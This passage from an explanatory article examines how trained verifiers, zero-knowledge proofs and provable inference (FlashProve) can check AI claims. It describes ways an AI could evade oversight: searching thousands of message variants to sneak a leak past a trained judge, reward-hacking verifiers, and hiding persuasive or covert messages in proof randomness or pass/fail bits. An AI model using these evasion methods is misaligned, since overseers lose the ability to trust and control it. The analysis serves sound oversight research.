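The number base also had a small effect. The researchers used base 210 instead of base 10, and in a separate comparison of 68 bases, those with more prime factors gave success rates a few percentage points higher.

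The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proofs for a fixed verifier, but it doesn't involve any real gap in knowledge, because the verifier could quickly run Euclid's algorithm itself. For now, each type of question also needs its own trained model. Paradise's slides from the same MIT course, *Self-Proving Models* (2026), list a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as an open problem.

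### Training the verifier as well

Hand-written verifiers need an exact rule for what counts as a right answer. Hammond and Adam-Day are interested in tasks where writing such a rule is impractical, such as checking that a program does what an English description asks. In their neural interactive proofs, the verifier is also a neural network, and it learns from examples with known answers what to ask the prover.

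Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. In their game, a prover sends one message about a problem, and a verifier decides whether to accept it. The verifier scores well when its decision is right, and the prover scores well when the verifier accepts. Anil and colleagues tried this only with small models and simple problems. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used language models, with a small one as the verifier and a large one playing two kinds of prover. The helpful prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier of a correct solution, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing it of an incorrect one. The main aim was to make the solutions easier for people to follow.

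Let $a$ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim when it talks to the prover it was trained with, and $b$ its highest error rate on any false claim. In Hammond and Adam-Day's game, the verifier minimises $a + b$ and the prover minimises $a - b$, so the prover does best when the verifier accepts every claim, true or false. They call the result a valid proof system if the error rates for completeness and soundness add up to less than 1. A verifier that ignores the prover and tosses a coin just misses this threshold, because its error rates add up to exactly 1.

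They prove that valid proof systems correspond to the equilibria of this game when the verifier moves first. The verifier commits to a way of asking and deciding, knowing that the prover will then choose its best response. The order matters because the game can otherwise have equilibria in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores every message, which leaves the prover no reason to send anything better. Neither can do better by changing alone, but the exchange proves nothing. Paradise's slides make the same point about order for single-message proofs.

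Hammond and Adam-Day demonstrate another flaw in the original game using a toy problem with four inputs. A valid proof system exists for this problem, but it isn't an equilibrium of the game because the prover can raise its average score by abandoning it. When the verifier moves first, the only equilibrium isn't a valid proof system.

The table lists the protocols being compared. The last column gives the class of problems that each could decide if the provers had unlimited computing power and everyone played perfectly.

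| Protocol | Provers | How it works | Theoretical reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | One message, then a decision | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | A helpful or a hostile prover, chosen at random, points out one feature of the input | MA, roughly NP with coin tosses |
| Debate | 2 | The provers argue for opposing answers | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | The verifier asks questions over several rounds | PSPACE |
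| Multi-prover version | 2 | The verifier cross-examines two provers that share a goal but can't confer | NEXP, where even a witness may be exponentially long |

The theory uses the worst error on any input, but training can only reduce errors on the examples available. A verifier that is right on 99 per cent of its test cases but always accepts one false claim has $b = 1$, so it doesn't count as valid. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding another network that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails, though they didn't use one in their experiments. They also show that average performance is a good guide to the worst case when the problem is regular enough.

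### Zero-knowledge between trained networks

Hammond and Adam-Day also define zero-knowledge versions of the two protocols in which a verifier questions provers that don't oppose each other. They add two networks to the game. One is a nosy verifier that tries to draw something useful out of the prover. The other is a simulator, which sees the problem and its right answer and tries to produce the same conversations that the nosy verifier has. They measure the leak by

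$$\max_x \ \frac{1}{2} \sum_m \Big| \Pr[\text{real conversation} = m] - \Pr[\text{simulated conversation} = m] \Big|.$$

Suppose there are only two possible conversations. If they really occur 70 and 30 per cent of the time, and the simulator produces each half the time, the distance between the real and simulated distributions is $\tfrac12(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2$. The nosy verifier is trained to increase this distance and the simulator to reduce it. Training also subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance from the prover's usual score, so the prover learns to send messages that the simulator could have produced.

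This is stricter than the usual definition in some ways. It requires the two sets of conversations to have nearly the same probabilities, whereas cryptographers often require only that no efficient program can tell them apart. It also covers false claims, not only true ones. In practice, though, the guarantee is weaker because it doesn't cover every efficient verifier. The prover faces only the nosy verifier that training finds, and a better one might learn more.

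### Graphs and buggy programs

In Hammond and Adam-Day's simpler experiment, the task was to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices each, half of them isomorphic. The verifier's network had too few layers to tell all the pairs apart by itself, so the researchers knew the best score it could reach without help. The prover's network had more layers.

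The verifier learned to classify almost every pair of graphs correctly with the single-prover question-and-answer protocol. The original game, debate and the multi-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against reading much into this ranking, because the task has an easy solution that suits the single-prover protocol. The verifier picks a vertex in one graph and asks the prover for the matching vertex in the other. The verifier can't ask anything in the original game, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone.

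They also tested the zero-knowledge variant on this task. When they increased the penalty for leaking, the distance between real and simulated conversations tended to fall. This suggests that training can reduce what a prover gives away, but a downward trend on small graphs is far from enough to show that the leak is negligible.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary oversight. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with correct Python solutions. For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini altered one correct solution to introduce a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters, and the researchers confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. In the single-prover protocol, the prover had to argue that the program was correct whether or not it was, in messages of at most 150 words. The verifier was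 told that half the programs had bugs. The researchers fine-tuned both models for eight rounds on the conversations in which they had succeeded.

Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained to work alone. The single-prover and multi-prover versions did best, improving on it by around 11 per cent. So even a prover that always argued for acceptance helped the verifier more than it misled it on average, presumably because its answers gave the verifier something to check. Hammond and Adam-Day report accuracy and worst-case failures for this experiment, but not how much the zero-knowledge variant leaked.

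The 11 per cent may be due as much to the training as to the protocols. The verifier that worked alone, like the one in debate, had started out accepting too few programs. Fine-tuning made this tendency worse because it used only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed right. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' accuracy changed only a little, rising for some and falling for others. Most of the protocols' original advantage may therefore have come from the lone verifier's poor training. The change also improved every protocol's worst-case performance, especially debate's.

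### How often provers mislead trained verifiers

To estimate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations about each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had significantly fewer of these than the lone verifier, and the multi-prover version had the fewest. This count is the most direct evidence in their work on how reliably a verifier fails, but it probably understates how often a prover can mislead the verifier. A program that the verifier gets wrong 80 per cent of the time has only an 11 per cent chance of being counted. The count also includes correct programs that the verifier rejected, which a prover arguing for acceptance would not have been trying to bring about.

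The prover's task was also limited. GPT-4o-mini chose the bugs, and the prover could only argue about the program it was given. A dishonest AI that writes the program itself could look for bugs that this verifier tends to miss.

Hammond and Adam-Day summarise several related experiments from 2024. In the OpenAI work, the verifier became harder to fool as training went on. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the provers made the verifier more accurate in debate, but not when a single prover argued for an answer assigned to it. Kenton and colleagues, who didn't train their models on the protocols, found that debate beat the single-prover setup but was only slightly better than the judge deciding alone. These results are mildly encouraging for debate. However, average accuracy can rise while a prover still has reliable ways to win on particular questions. The verifier in the OpenAI experiment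 also kept learning from the sneaky prover's attempts, but once a verifier is in use and no longer changes, the prover may keep improving.

### What proven soundness adds

With a sound protocol, a false claim passes only if the verifier's random choices are unlucky, even if the prover has a copy of the verifier's code. A trained verifier's errors depend mostly on the claim and how the prover presents it, so a prover that finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

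Suppose a company trains a judge to block messages that reveal where a user lives, and tests show that it wrongly passes one such message in 1,000. An AI trying to leak the location can write 5,000 versions of the message and try each on a copy of the judge. If the judge's mistakes are scattered at random among the versions, the AI has more than a 99 per cent chance of finding one that passes, such as "two doors down from the bakery on the square". The measured error rate is accurate for typical messages, but not for messages the AI selects because they pass.

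Reinforcement learning performs much the same search, even if nobody intends it to, because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier is sound and its error is tiny, the only reliable way to earn the reward is to give correct answers. Otherwise, the model may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

A hand-written verifier isn't necessarily sound. For example, a hand-written program that runs ten tests on a piece of code will accept code that works on those ten inputs and fails on all others. This matters because training against automatic checks has become common. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a version of their own method. Lambert and colleagues introduced it in late 2024 with Tülu 3, a family of open language models, and within months other researchers had applied it to medical reasoning and robotics. In slides, Paradise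 describes this as adoption only "sort of", and notes that the verifiers have rarely been provably sound. As a question for future work, Paradise asks what happens when soundness holds only on average. Optimistically, this could still provide a useful, weaker guarantee, but models might instead learn to hack the verifier.

Trained verifiers cover tasks that no hand-written verifier can, and many of those tasks might otherwise go unchecked. But training them requires examples with known answers. Hammond and Adam-Day knew which programs had bugs because they had inserted the bugs themselves, and the OpenAI game also requires labels showing which solutions are correct. Overseers don't have such labels for questions that are beyond them, which is also the problem with the reporter in the diamond vault. Hammond and Adam-Day also point out that the training partly consists of teaching a powerful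 model to mislead a weaker one, and that such a model might go on to manipulate people. They say that the method shouldn't yet be understood as guaranteeing safety.

### Proving that a judge accepted

A trained judge does remove one obstacle to cryptographic proofs. Nobody can write a lawyer's judgement as a circuit, but a judge $J$ with fixed weights is already a long sequence of simple calculations. This gives an exact relation,

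$$R_J(x, w) = 1 \iff J \text{ accepts the argument } w \text{ for the claim } x,$$

and anyone with the weights can check it efficiently. The zero-knowledge theorem for NP therefore applies. A company could prove that it has a confidential argument that persuades $J$, without showing the argument to anyone.

The proof would establish only that $J$ accepts. An argument that misleads $J$ into accepting is still a valid witness for $R_J$, so the proof will pass verification. Even if the proof system has an error of $2^{-128}$, the overseer's conclusion is no more reliable than the judge.

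A proof that such an argument merely exists would be almost useless. Using 1,000 common words, one can write $10^{450}$ different texts of 150 words. If $J$ wrongly accepts just one in a trillion of them for some false claim, it would still accept $10^{438}$ texts. So $J$ probably accepts some argument for nearly every claim, including the false ones. A proof of knowledge is somewhat better, because it shows that the prover has found such a text, but the overseer then has to assume that misleading texts are hard to find. Cryptographers make a similar assumption about hash functions, which experts have spent years trying to break. A trained judge has usually not been tested this way, and an AI trained by reinforcement learning to win the judge's approval has already had a lot of practice at finding texts that it accepts.

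## What an overseer gains and loses when the witness stays hidden

The obvious remedy for an overseer who doubts the judge is to read the argument, which a zero-knowledge proof is designed to prevent. Hiding the witness doesn't make the overseer more confident in the claim, so there must be some other reason to do it, and many oversight tasks provide none.

### What the overseer can no longer do

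People often find out that they asked for the wrong thing by seeing the evidence. The company's specification for a sorting program, for example, allowed one that always returns an empty list. Anyone who opens the program will see the problem, but a valid zero-knowledge proof that the AI has a program meeting the specification would not reveal it.

An overseer who has the witness can also usually answer questions beyond the original one. Someone who has the colouring of a graph can count the red vertices, or check whether the colouring still works after an edge is added. With a zero-knowledge proof, each of these questions needs its own relation and proof, which the prover can refuse to give. A mathematician who reads a new proof may also learn methods that work on other problems, but can't do so if its author has only shown in zero-knowledge that a Lean file of the proof exists.

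An overseer can save effort even when nothing is hidden. For example, an AI might claim that no five of 1,000 companies all traded with one another. The overseer already has the table of transfers, and none of it is secret. An ordinary interactive proof is enough to spare the overseer from checking all 8.25 trillion groups of five.

A developer that oversees its own AI system has no reason to let the system keep a witness secret. Hiding the witness is more useful when the overseer is an outsider, such as a regulator or a foreign government, and the company that runs the AI has confidential information to protect. The company's staff can then read the witness, while the outsider receives only the proof.

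### Reasons to keep the evidence secret

The most familiar reason to hide a witness is to protect a trade secret, such as a model's weights. Another is to keep test questions confidential, since developers could train their AI models on published ones. But a developer whose model scores poorly on a confidential test may suspect unfair marking. The testing organisation could commit to its questions and answer key before the test, and later prove in zero-knowledge that the score follows from them. This would rule out changing the key afterwards. However, the proof wouldn't reveal a wrong answer in the key, which the developer might have spotted quickly by reading the question.

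The two sides could instead show the evidence to a reviewer they both trust, who can notice a bad question or judge how serious a danger is. A zero-knowledge proof seems worth the trouble mainly when no such reviewer exists, as between rival states, or when a large and suspicious public has to be convinced.

The other main reason to keep the witness hidden is that it is dangerous. A zero-knowledge proof helps here only if a program can check the witness efficiently. A program can test a method for breaking into a computer on a copy of the software. But checking an AI's claim to have found a more harmful biological virus would take a laboratory experiment, and no proof about a file can replace that.

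### Proving that a program has a flaw

Suppose an AI finds an input that makes a widely used program leak its users' passwords. If the AI's developer publishes the input, criminals can use it at once. If the developer tells only the program's maintainers, they may not take the report seriously. A zero-knowledge proof would show everyone that the flaw is real without revealing the input.

Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, describe a tool that does this for ordinary software. The program $P$ and a limit $T$ on the number of steps are public, and the witness $w$ is the harmful input. The relation is

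$$R\big((P, T), w\big) = 1 \iff P \text{, run on } w \text{, commits a forbidden error within } T \text{ steps}.$$

One forbidden error is writing outside the memory that the program has set aside. The smallest example is GRIT, a program that converts pictures for the Game Boy Advance. For a certain type of image, GRIT leaves no room for the colour table but copies the table in anyway, so a 12-byte table overwrites 12 bytes of something else.

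To prove this, the tool translates $P$ into instructions for a simple imaginary computer. The prover runs the program on $w$ and keeps a secret record of every step. A large circuit then checks that each step follows from the one before. It also sorts the reads and writes by address and time, and checks that every read returns the last value written to that address. If step 40 writes 7 to some address and step 95 is the next to read it, step 95 must read 7. Finally, the circuit checks that a forbidden error occurred. The prover shows in zero-knowledge that it has a record that passes these checks.

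The details of the relation matter here as much as they do in Lean. Some errors appear only when the program's data lie in certain places in memory, so Cuéllar and colleagues let the prover choose the layout. A dishonest prover could then make two blocks of data overlap. If the program freed one block and kept using the other, it would seem to be using freed memory, and a correct program would appear to have a flaw. The tool prevents this by fixing separate regions in advance and checking that the program never allocates the same one twice.

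Leaks are harder to define. A program leaks a secret if changing only the secret can change what an outsider sees. Checking this directly takes two runs, which doubles the size of the statement, so the tool follows labelled data through a single run instead. Security tools often use a similar method, but they are designed to give false warnings rather than miss leaks. They might flag a function that reads a secret but always returns "true". A programmer looking for mistakes can tolerate a false warning, but here it would let someone prove a leak that doesn't exist. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore count data as secret only when it is certain to be secret, so their tool can't prove some real leaks.

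They tested it on three known flaws. The largest was Heartbleed, found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of internet traffic. A user could send a short message, claim it was long, and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever came after it in memory, which might include other people's passwords.

| Program | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
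|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT (image converter) | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These figures come from a machine with 128 processor cores. The full OpenSSL run had 25 million steps, but most of them didn't depend on the secret input, so both sides could run those openly. An ordinary computer takes about a thousandth of a second to run 1.3 million simple instructions. Hiding the input therefore made the check roughly 100 million times slower than running the program on it directly.

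The statement also gives something away. Everyone learns $T$, and in the OpenSSL case something about the types of instruction involved in the leak. Zero-knowledge covers only what the proof adds to the statement, so whoever writes the statement has to consider what a reader could work out from it. Cuéllar and colleagues call for a formal way to measure this. All three flaws were already public, so nobody's security depended on the answer. (The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work, and the tool can write its statements in a shared format called SIEVE IR.)

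Memory errors suit this method because a program can recognise them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic report that an earlier model found 112 apparent bugs in the Firefox browser, and that a standard tool for detecting memory errors confirmed them all. The severity of a flaw is still a matter of judgement. Human experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the newer model in 89 per cent of 198 reports. A proof could show that a flaw exists, but not that the maintainers should fix it first.

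### The secret quantum circuit

In March 2026, Google researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to support their claim of a new attack on elliptic-curve cryptography while keeping its design secret. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on this cryptography, in which finding someone's secret key is related to the secret-exponent problem. Ordinary computers can't feasibly find the key, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a way to run this algorithm with far fewer computing resources.

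A false alarm could also do damage, because a cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it. Babbush and Neven (2026) point out in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that unsupported estimates can themselves be an attack on public confidence. The researchers therefore wanted people to be able to check the estimate without seeing the design.

Their proof covers one part of the attack, a circuit that adds two points on the curve used by Bitcoin. They made two versions. For the one that needs less memory, they proved that they have a circuit, with a published hash, that

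- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory), 2.7 million of the most expensive gates and 17 million operations in all, and
- gives the right answer on 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit itself.

The circuit doesn't have to be right every time, because if 1 per cent of its results are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most 1 per cent of the time. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs passes 9,024 random tests with probability below

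$$0.99^{9024} < 2^{-130}.$$

The error has to be this small because a prover can retry any Fiat–Shamir proof in private, in this case by changing the circuit slightly.

The step from this circuit to the whole attack is ordinary arithmetic that anyone can check. The attack uses the circuit 28 times and looks up values in a table each time, which comes to

$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \cdot 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

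expensive gates, within the announced limit of 90 million. The best-known claims rest on more than this. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, using the version of the circuit that needs fewer gates. That depends on assumptions about the speed and error rate of a machine that nobody has built, and the proof doesn't cover them.

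Hiding the circuit also weakened the proof in one respect. The software first produces a proof based on hash functions that isn't zero-knowledge, then wraps it in a second proof that is. The second proof relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that it is sound only because nobody has such a machine yet.

### A forged proof that passed

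Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof without a quantum computer. The proof, published in April, was for a circuit that supposedly did the same task with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and none of the gates that are hardest to run. Google's original verification software accepted it. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how Trail of Bits did this without a better circuit. The company found mistakes in the program that tests the secret circuit and counts its qubits and operations, then wrote an input that made the program count wrongly.

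The cryptography worked as intended, and the proof correctly showed that the testing program had accepted some secret input. But the testing program was the verification predicate, and its mistakes meant that it could accept an input even if no circuit with those resource requirements existed. Google has corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says that the mistakes don't affect Google's scientific claims.

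Anyone who could have read the forged circuit would have found the trick. With the circuit hidden, the only clue was the claim that it used no resource-intensive gates, since no real circuit could do the job without them. Trail of Bits could just as easily have claimed a believable number, and the forgery would then have looked like a genuine advance. This seems to be the best practical argument against hiding evidence. A mistake in the predicate is bad in any proof system, but people are far less likely to notice it when the witness is secret.

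Google did publish the testing program, which is how Trail of Bits found the mistakes. An overseer who has to accept a hidden witness should insist that the testing program be published, and should pay experts to attack it before relying on it. In Trail of Bits' view, zero-knowledge systems shift trust from the experts who read the evidence to programming languages, compilers and the people who design proof systems.

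Trail of Bits also doubts that a proof can replace eventual publication. Defenders use the technical details of a flaw, and other researchers need such details to improve on a result. The usual practice is to publish them 30 days after a repair becomes available. Babbush and colleagues answer that systems based on elliptic curves will take unusually long to repair, so a long delay is consistent with that practice. The consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) considers zero-knowledge proofs reasonable in principle for a disclosure problem with no good precedent. This seems right as long as the secrecy is temporary. Anthropic could describe its attack on the HAWK signature scheme openly because no deployed system used HAWK.

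### Sealing a finding with a hash

Publishing a hash of the finding is much easier. Anthropic did this for flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in other people's software. Maintainers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of them at the time of the announcement, so Carlini and colleagues left out the details and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They printed hashes of the reports and promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of telling the maintainers. One hash is for a report on a flaw in an unnamed program of the kind that cloud companies use to isolate their customers from one another.

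Once the document is public, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A match shows that Anthropic had that exact document when it published the hash, because nobody can feasibly write a different one with the same hash. It doesn't show that the document is right, since a false report can be hashed in the same way.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes of sealed findings, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. By then, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by the company's models and confirmed 6,009 of them. The other 367, about 6 per cent, didn't hold up, and nobody could have told which ones from their hashes. Confidence that a sealed finding is real comes from the firms' reviews and from maintainers' repairs.

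The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only that the hash existed by the day they saw it themselves.

A prover can also publish hashes of many predictions and open only the ones that came true. Someone who publishes hashes of all 1,024 possible predictions for ten coin tosses can later open the correct one. Anthropic limits this by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the failures.

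A hash and a zero-knowledge proof can work together. For a flaw in a program, the relation would be

$$R\big((P, T, h), w\big) = 1 \iff \text{hash}(w) = h \ \text{ and } \ P \text{ commits a forbidden error on } w \text{ within } T \text{ steps}.$$

A zero-knowledge proof about a sealed input shows immediately that the input works, and when the owner publishes the input, anyone can check that it is the same one. Google's proof does this for its circuits.

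### Comparing warheads

Rival states have the strongest case for hiding the witness, because neither will accept the other's reviewer. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. The inspectors want to know that each object handed over is a real warhead, but its design is among the host's most closely guarded secrets. They could use an information barrier, a device that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides then have to trust a complicated machine. The host worries that it might leak the design, and the inspectors that the host has rigged the light.

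Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), propose never recording the secret. They explain the idea with an example in which Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number.

1. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in a pair contain the same number of marbles, which is large and random and differs from pair to pair.
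2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals.

If the bags hold 40 marbles each and the last two buckets held 612 each, Bob finds 652 in each bucket. He learns almost nothing about the bags, because he doesn't know how many marbles the buckets held before. If the bags held 40 and 38, Alice would need a pair of buckets that also differed by two to make the totals match, and Bob would have to leave that pair until last, which happens one time in ten.

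*Nature* published the full proposal two years later as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Neutrons pass through the object and leave marks in an array of detectors behind it. The host secretly preloads the detectors with the "negative" of a reference warhead, so that a matching object brings every point of the image up to the same total. Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 and the reference warhead lets through 1,200 neutrons at one point in the image, so the host preloads 3,800 there. A real warhead brings the count to 5,000, give or take about 70 for random variation. A fake that lets through 1,600 brings it to 5,400, which the inspectors would notice.

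The host could load 3,400 behind the fake instead. But the inspectors choose at random which array goes with which object, so half the time they will put the false negative behind the reference warhead and expose the cheat. A cheating host has a 1/32 chance of getting through five rounds, and slides by Glaser (2015) give the confidence at that point as 95 per cent. If everything matches, the inspectors see an even grey image that they could have drawn themselves.

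In the earlier simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. The magazine Cosmos describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared objects without revealing their design.

The relation here is physical and holds when the object and the reference affect a beam of neutrons in the same way, so a match doesn't show what either one is. *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that without a trusted reference, all the objects could match and still be empty containers. The inspectors could take the reference from a missile they choose themselves, but they would have to guard the reference from then on.

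Marleau and colleagues found other ways the comparison with cryptography fails. Repeating a test on a computer takes almost no time, while one neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. Failed tests also leak information. If the host positions the object slightly wrong, its edges show up in the image, and if the neutron source never switches on, the detectors display the whole secret negative. Both governments may also want to convince other countries that the warheads were real, but a zero-knowledge transcript can't do that because the two of them could have made it up together.

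AI oversight would have the same gap if it relied on comparing models. Proof that a rival's model is identical to an approved one is only as reassuring as the tests the approved model passed.

### Hiding a witness does not limit persuasion

The zero-knowledge property protects an honest prover, who follows the protocol, against a verifier who may try to learn more than whether the claim is true. It doesn't restrict what a dishonest prover puts in its messages, so it doesn't make it safe for a checker to listen to a dishonest AI. People sometimes assume it does, because they take "zero-knowledge" to mean that nothing but the truth of the claim can get through.

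The three-colouring protocol gives the prover plenty of room to send a message. Each time the prover opens a commitment, it sends the string $r$ that it used to seal the colour, and the verifier can't check that $r$ is random. If $r$ is 256 bits long, it can hold 32 characters of text. The prover opens two commitments in each round, so over 1,000 rounds it can send 64,000 characters, or about 10,000 words. An AI could prove a true claim about a graph and use the openings to argue that its overseer should give it internet access.

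An overseer can limit manipulation by having a program read the messages and report only "accept" or "reject". The overseer then sees one bit, much as the inspectors see one light on an information barrier. The program doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. For example, Lean's kernel can check a long proof that no person has read, even if the proof contains no secrets. Hiding the witness and limiting what the overseer sees are independent protections, so an overseer worried about manipulation needs the program whether or not the prover has anything to hide.

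The overseer should also choose the claims and write them. An AI that writes a claim can word it to persuade, and an AI that chooses which claims to prove can mislead with true ones, like the plant that reports only its one safe batch of readings. The checker must be a fixed and simple program. A language model that reads the messages and reports one bit can be persuaded by them, and Trail of Bits' forgery shows that hostile input can make ordinary code give wrong results too.

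An AI can send a message even if it reveals only a pass or fail for each claim. If it can choose the results of 1,000 checks, it can send 125 characters to anyone who knows the code. The message is unlikely to persuade a person who sees only ticks and crosses, but it might be long enough to give a short instruction to another AI system that reads the same log.

The filter has the same drawback as a hidden witness, since nobody sees the sorting program that returns an empty list. When the evidence isn't secret, the overseer can recover some of what it loses by using the program's verdict to determine whether anyone acts on the claim, then having people with no say in that decision read the evidence to look for mistakes in the specification.

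## Proving which model produced an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs are unusually well suited to commercial language models. The company that owns a model has a good reason to keep its weights secret, and the claim that those weights produced a given reply to a given prompt is precise. A model is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and other fixed steps, so checking the claim takes no human judgement.

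Suppose the company has published a commitment $c$ to its weights $W$. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, the relation is

$$R\big((c, x, y), (W, r)\big) = 1 \iff \text{Com}(W, r) = c \ \text{ and } \ M_W(x) = y,$$

where $r$ is the random string that seals the commitment and $M_W$ is the model with weights $W$. The prover is the company that runs the model. What the AI thinks of its own answer plays no part, since the reply is simply something the statement mentions, like the graph in three-colouring.

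Customers have no good way to check which model produced an answer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers or sending an old reply to a similar question. An intruder on the server could also alter replies. Statistical tests can compare a service's replies with those of a reference copy, but Song reports that they fail if the provider substitutes another model for 20 per cent of replies or fewer.

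### How FlashProve works

In November 2026, Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, of which only 17 billion or so are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures:

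1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes, and the resulting 6.5 MB file is good for roughly 16 million requests.
2. The model receives a prompt and produces a reply.
3. The prover goes through the computation, loading the weights one layer-sized segment at a time, and writes a proof of about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens. One GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough, along with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.
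4. The user runs the verifier on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

The limit of 16 million requests presumably exists because each proof reveals a few masked values derived from the weights, and enough of these values together could leak information about the weights.

At four bits each, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, so a vast number of different sets of weights share any given 6.5 MB commitment. A proof that suitable weights exist would therefore be worthless, so FlashProve is an argument of knowledge, which shows that the provider has the weights.

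The user also needs to know whose commitment it is, because a provider can commit to any weights and call them by a famous model's name. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a nominally huge model has weights that are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so running it takes very little computation. Every proof about such a model would still be valid. Ticong therefore advises customers, in the eWeek article *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, to get the commitment from someone they trust who vouches for the model. An outside evaluator could vouch for it without seeing the weights by testing the model, checking a proof for each reply, and publishing the commitment that the proofs matched.

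### What a proof costs

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a GPU common in data centres. Most of these are prompt tokens. In the main benchmark, each request had 1,024 tokens and the proof checked one new token, so at full speed the prover spent about nine seconds on each request. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) report in *Maverick* that a request proved on its own takes 58.8 seconds, so the higher speed probably comes from proving many requests together. Ticong adds that checking every token of a reply, instead of one, made no measurable difference to the speed.

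The FlashProve team compared this with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. These ratios compare proving with processing prompts. An ordinary service needs more time per token to generate a reply than to process a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for long replies.

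This is still a large improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that the 2024 system zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model.

A provider could reduce the cost by proving only some of its replies, as long as it commits to all of them before anyone chooses which ones it must prove. Requesting proofs of 100 randomly chosen replies would almost certainly expose a provider that uses a cheaper model for 5 per cent of replies, but would be unlikely to catch an intruder who alters one reply in 100,000. A customer who cares about one particular reply needs a proof of that reply.

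### What the Lean proofs cover

The team used Lean to prove that the FlashProve protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that this verifier accepts only what the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow, so there is a faster one in C++ for daily use. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but no theorem covers the C++ code.

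If two verifiers agree on tests, that is useful evidence, but the tests may miss a flaw that only a carefully forged proof would exploit. zkSecurity (2026) found such a flaw in the verifier of Jolt, another proof system. The verifier accepted a forged proof of an invalid computation until Jolt's developers fixed it. A cautious user could run both verifiers when a reply is important.

The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe FlashProve separately, and Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. Infobae reports that Claude helped to optimise the system, which is why the team included statements that people can audit.

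The prover has no formal guarantee. This matters little to users, because a sound verifier will reject a bad proof from a faulty prover. The risk is greater for the company, because a faulty prover could leak the model's weights. Song notes that the Lean proofs establish zero-knowledge for single requests but not yet for batches. Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. FlashProve is not designed to hide the model's architecture.

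### Why ordinary replies fail the test

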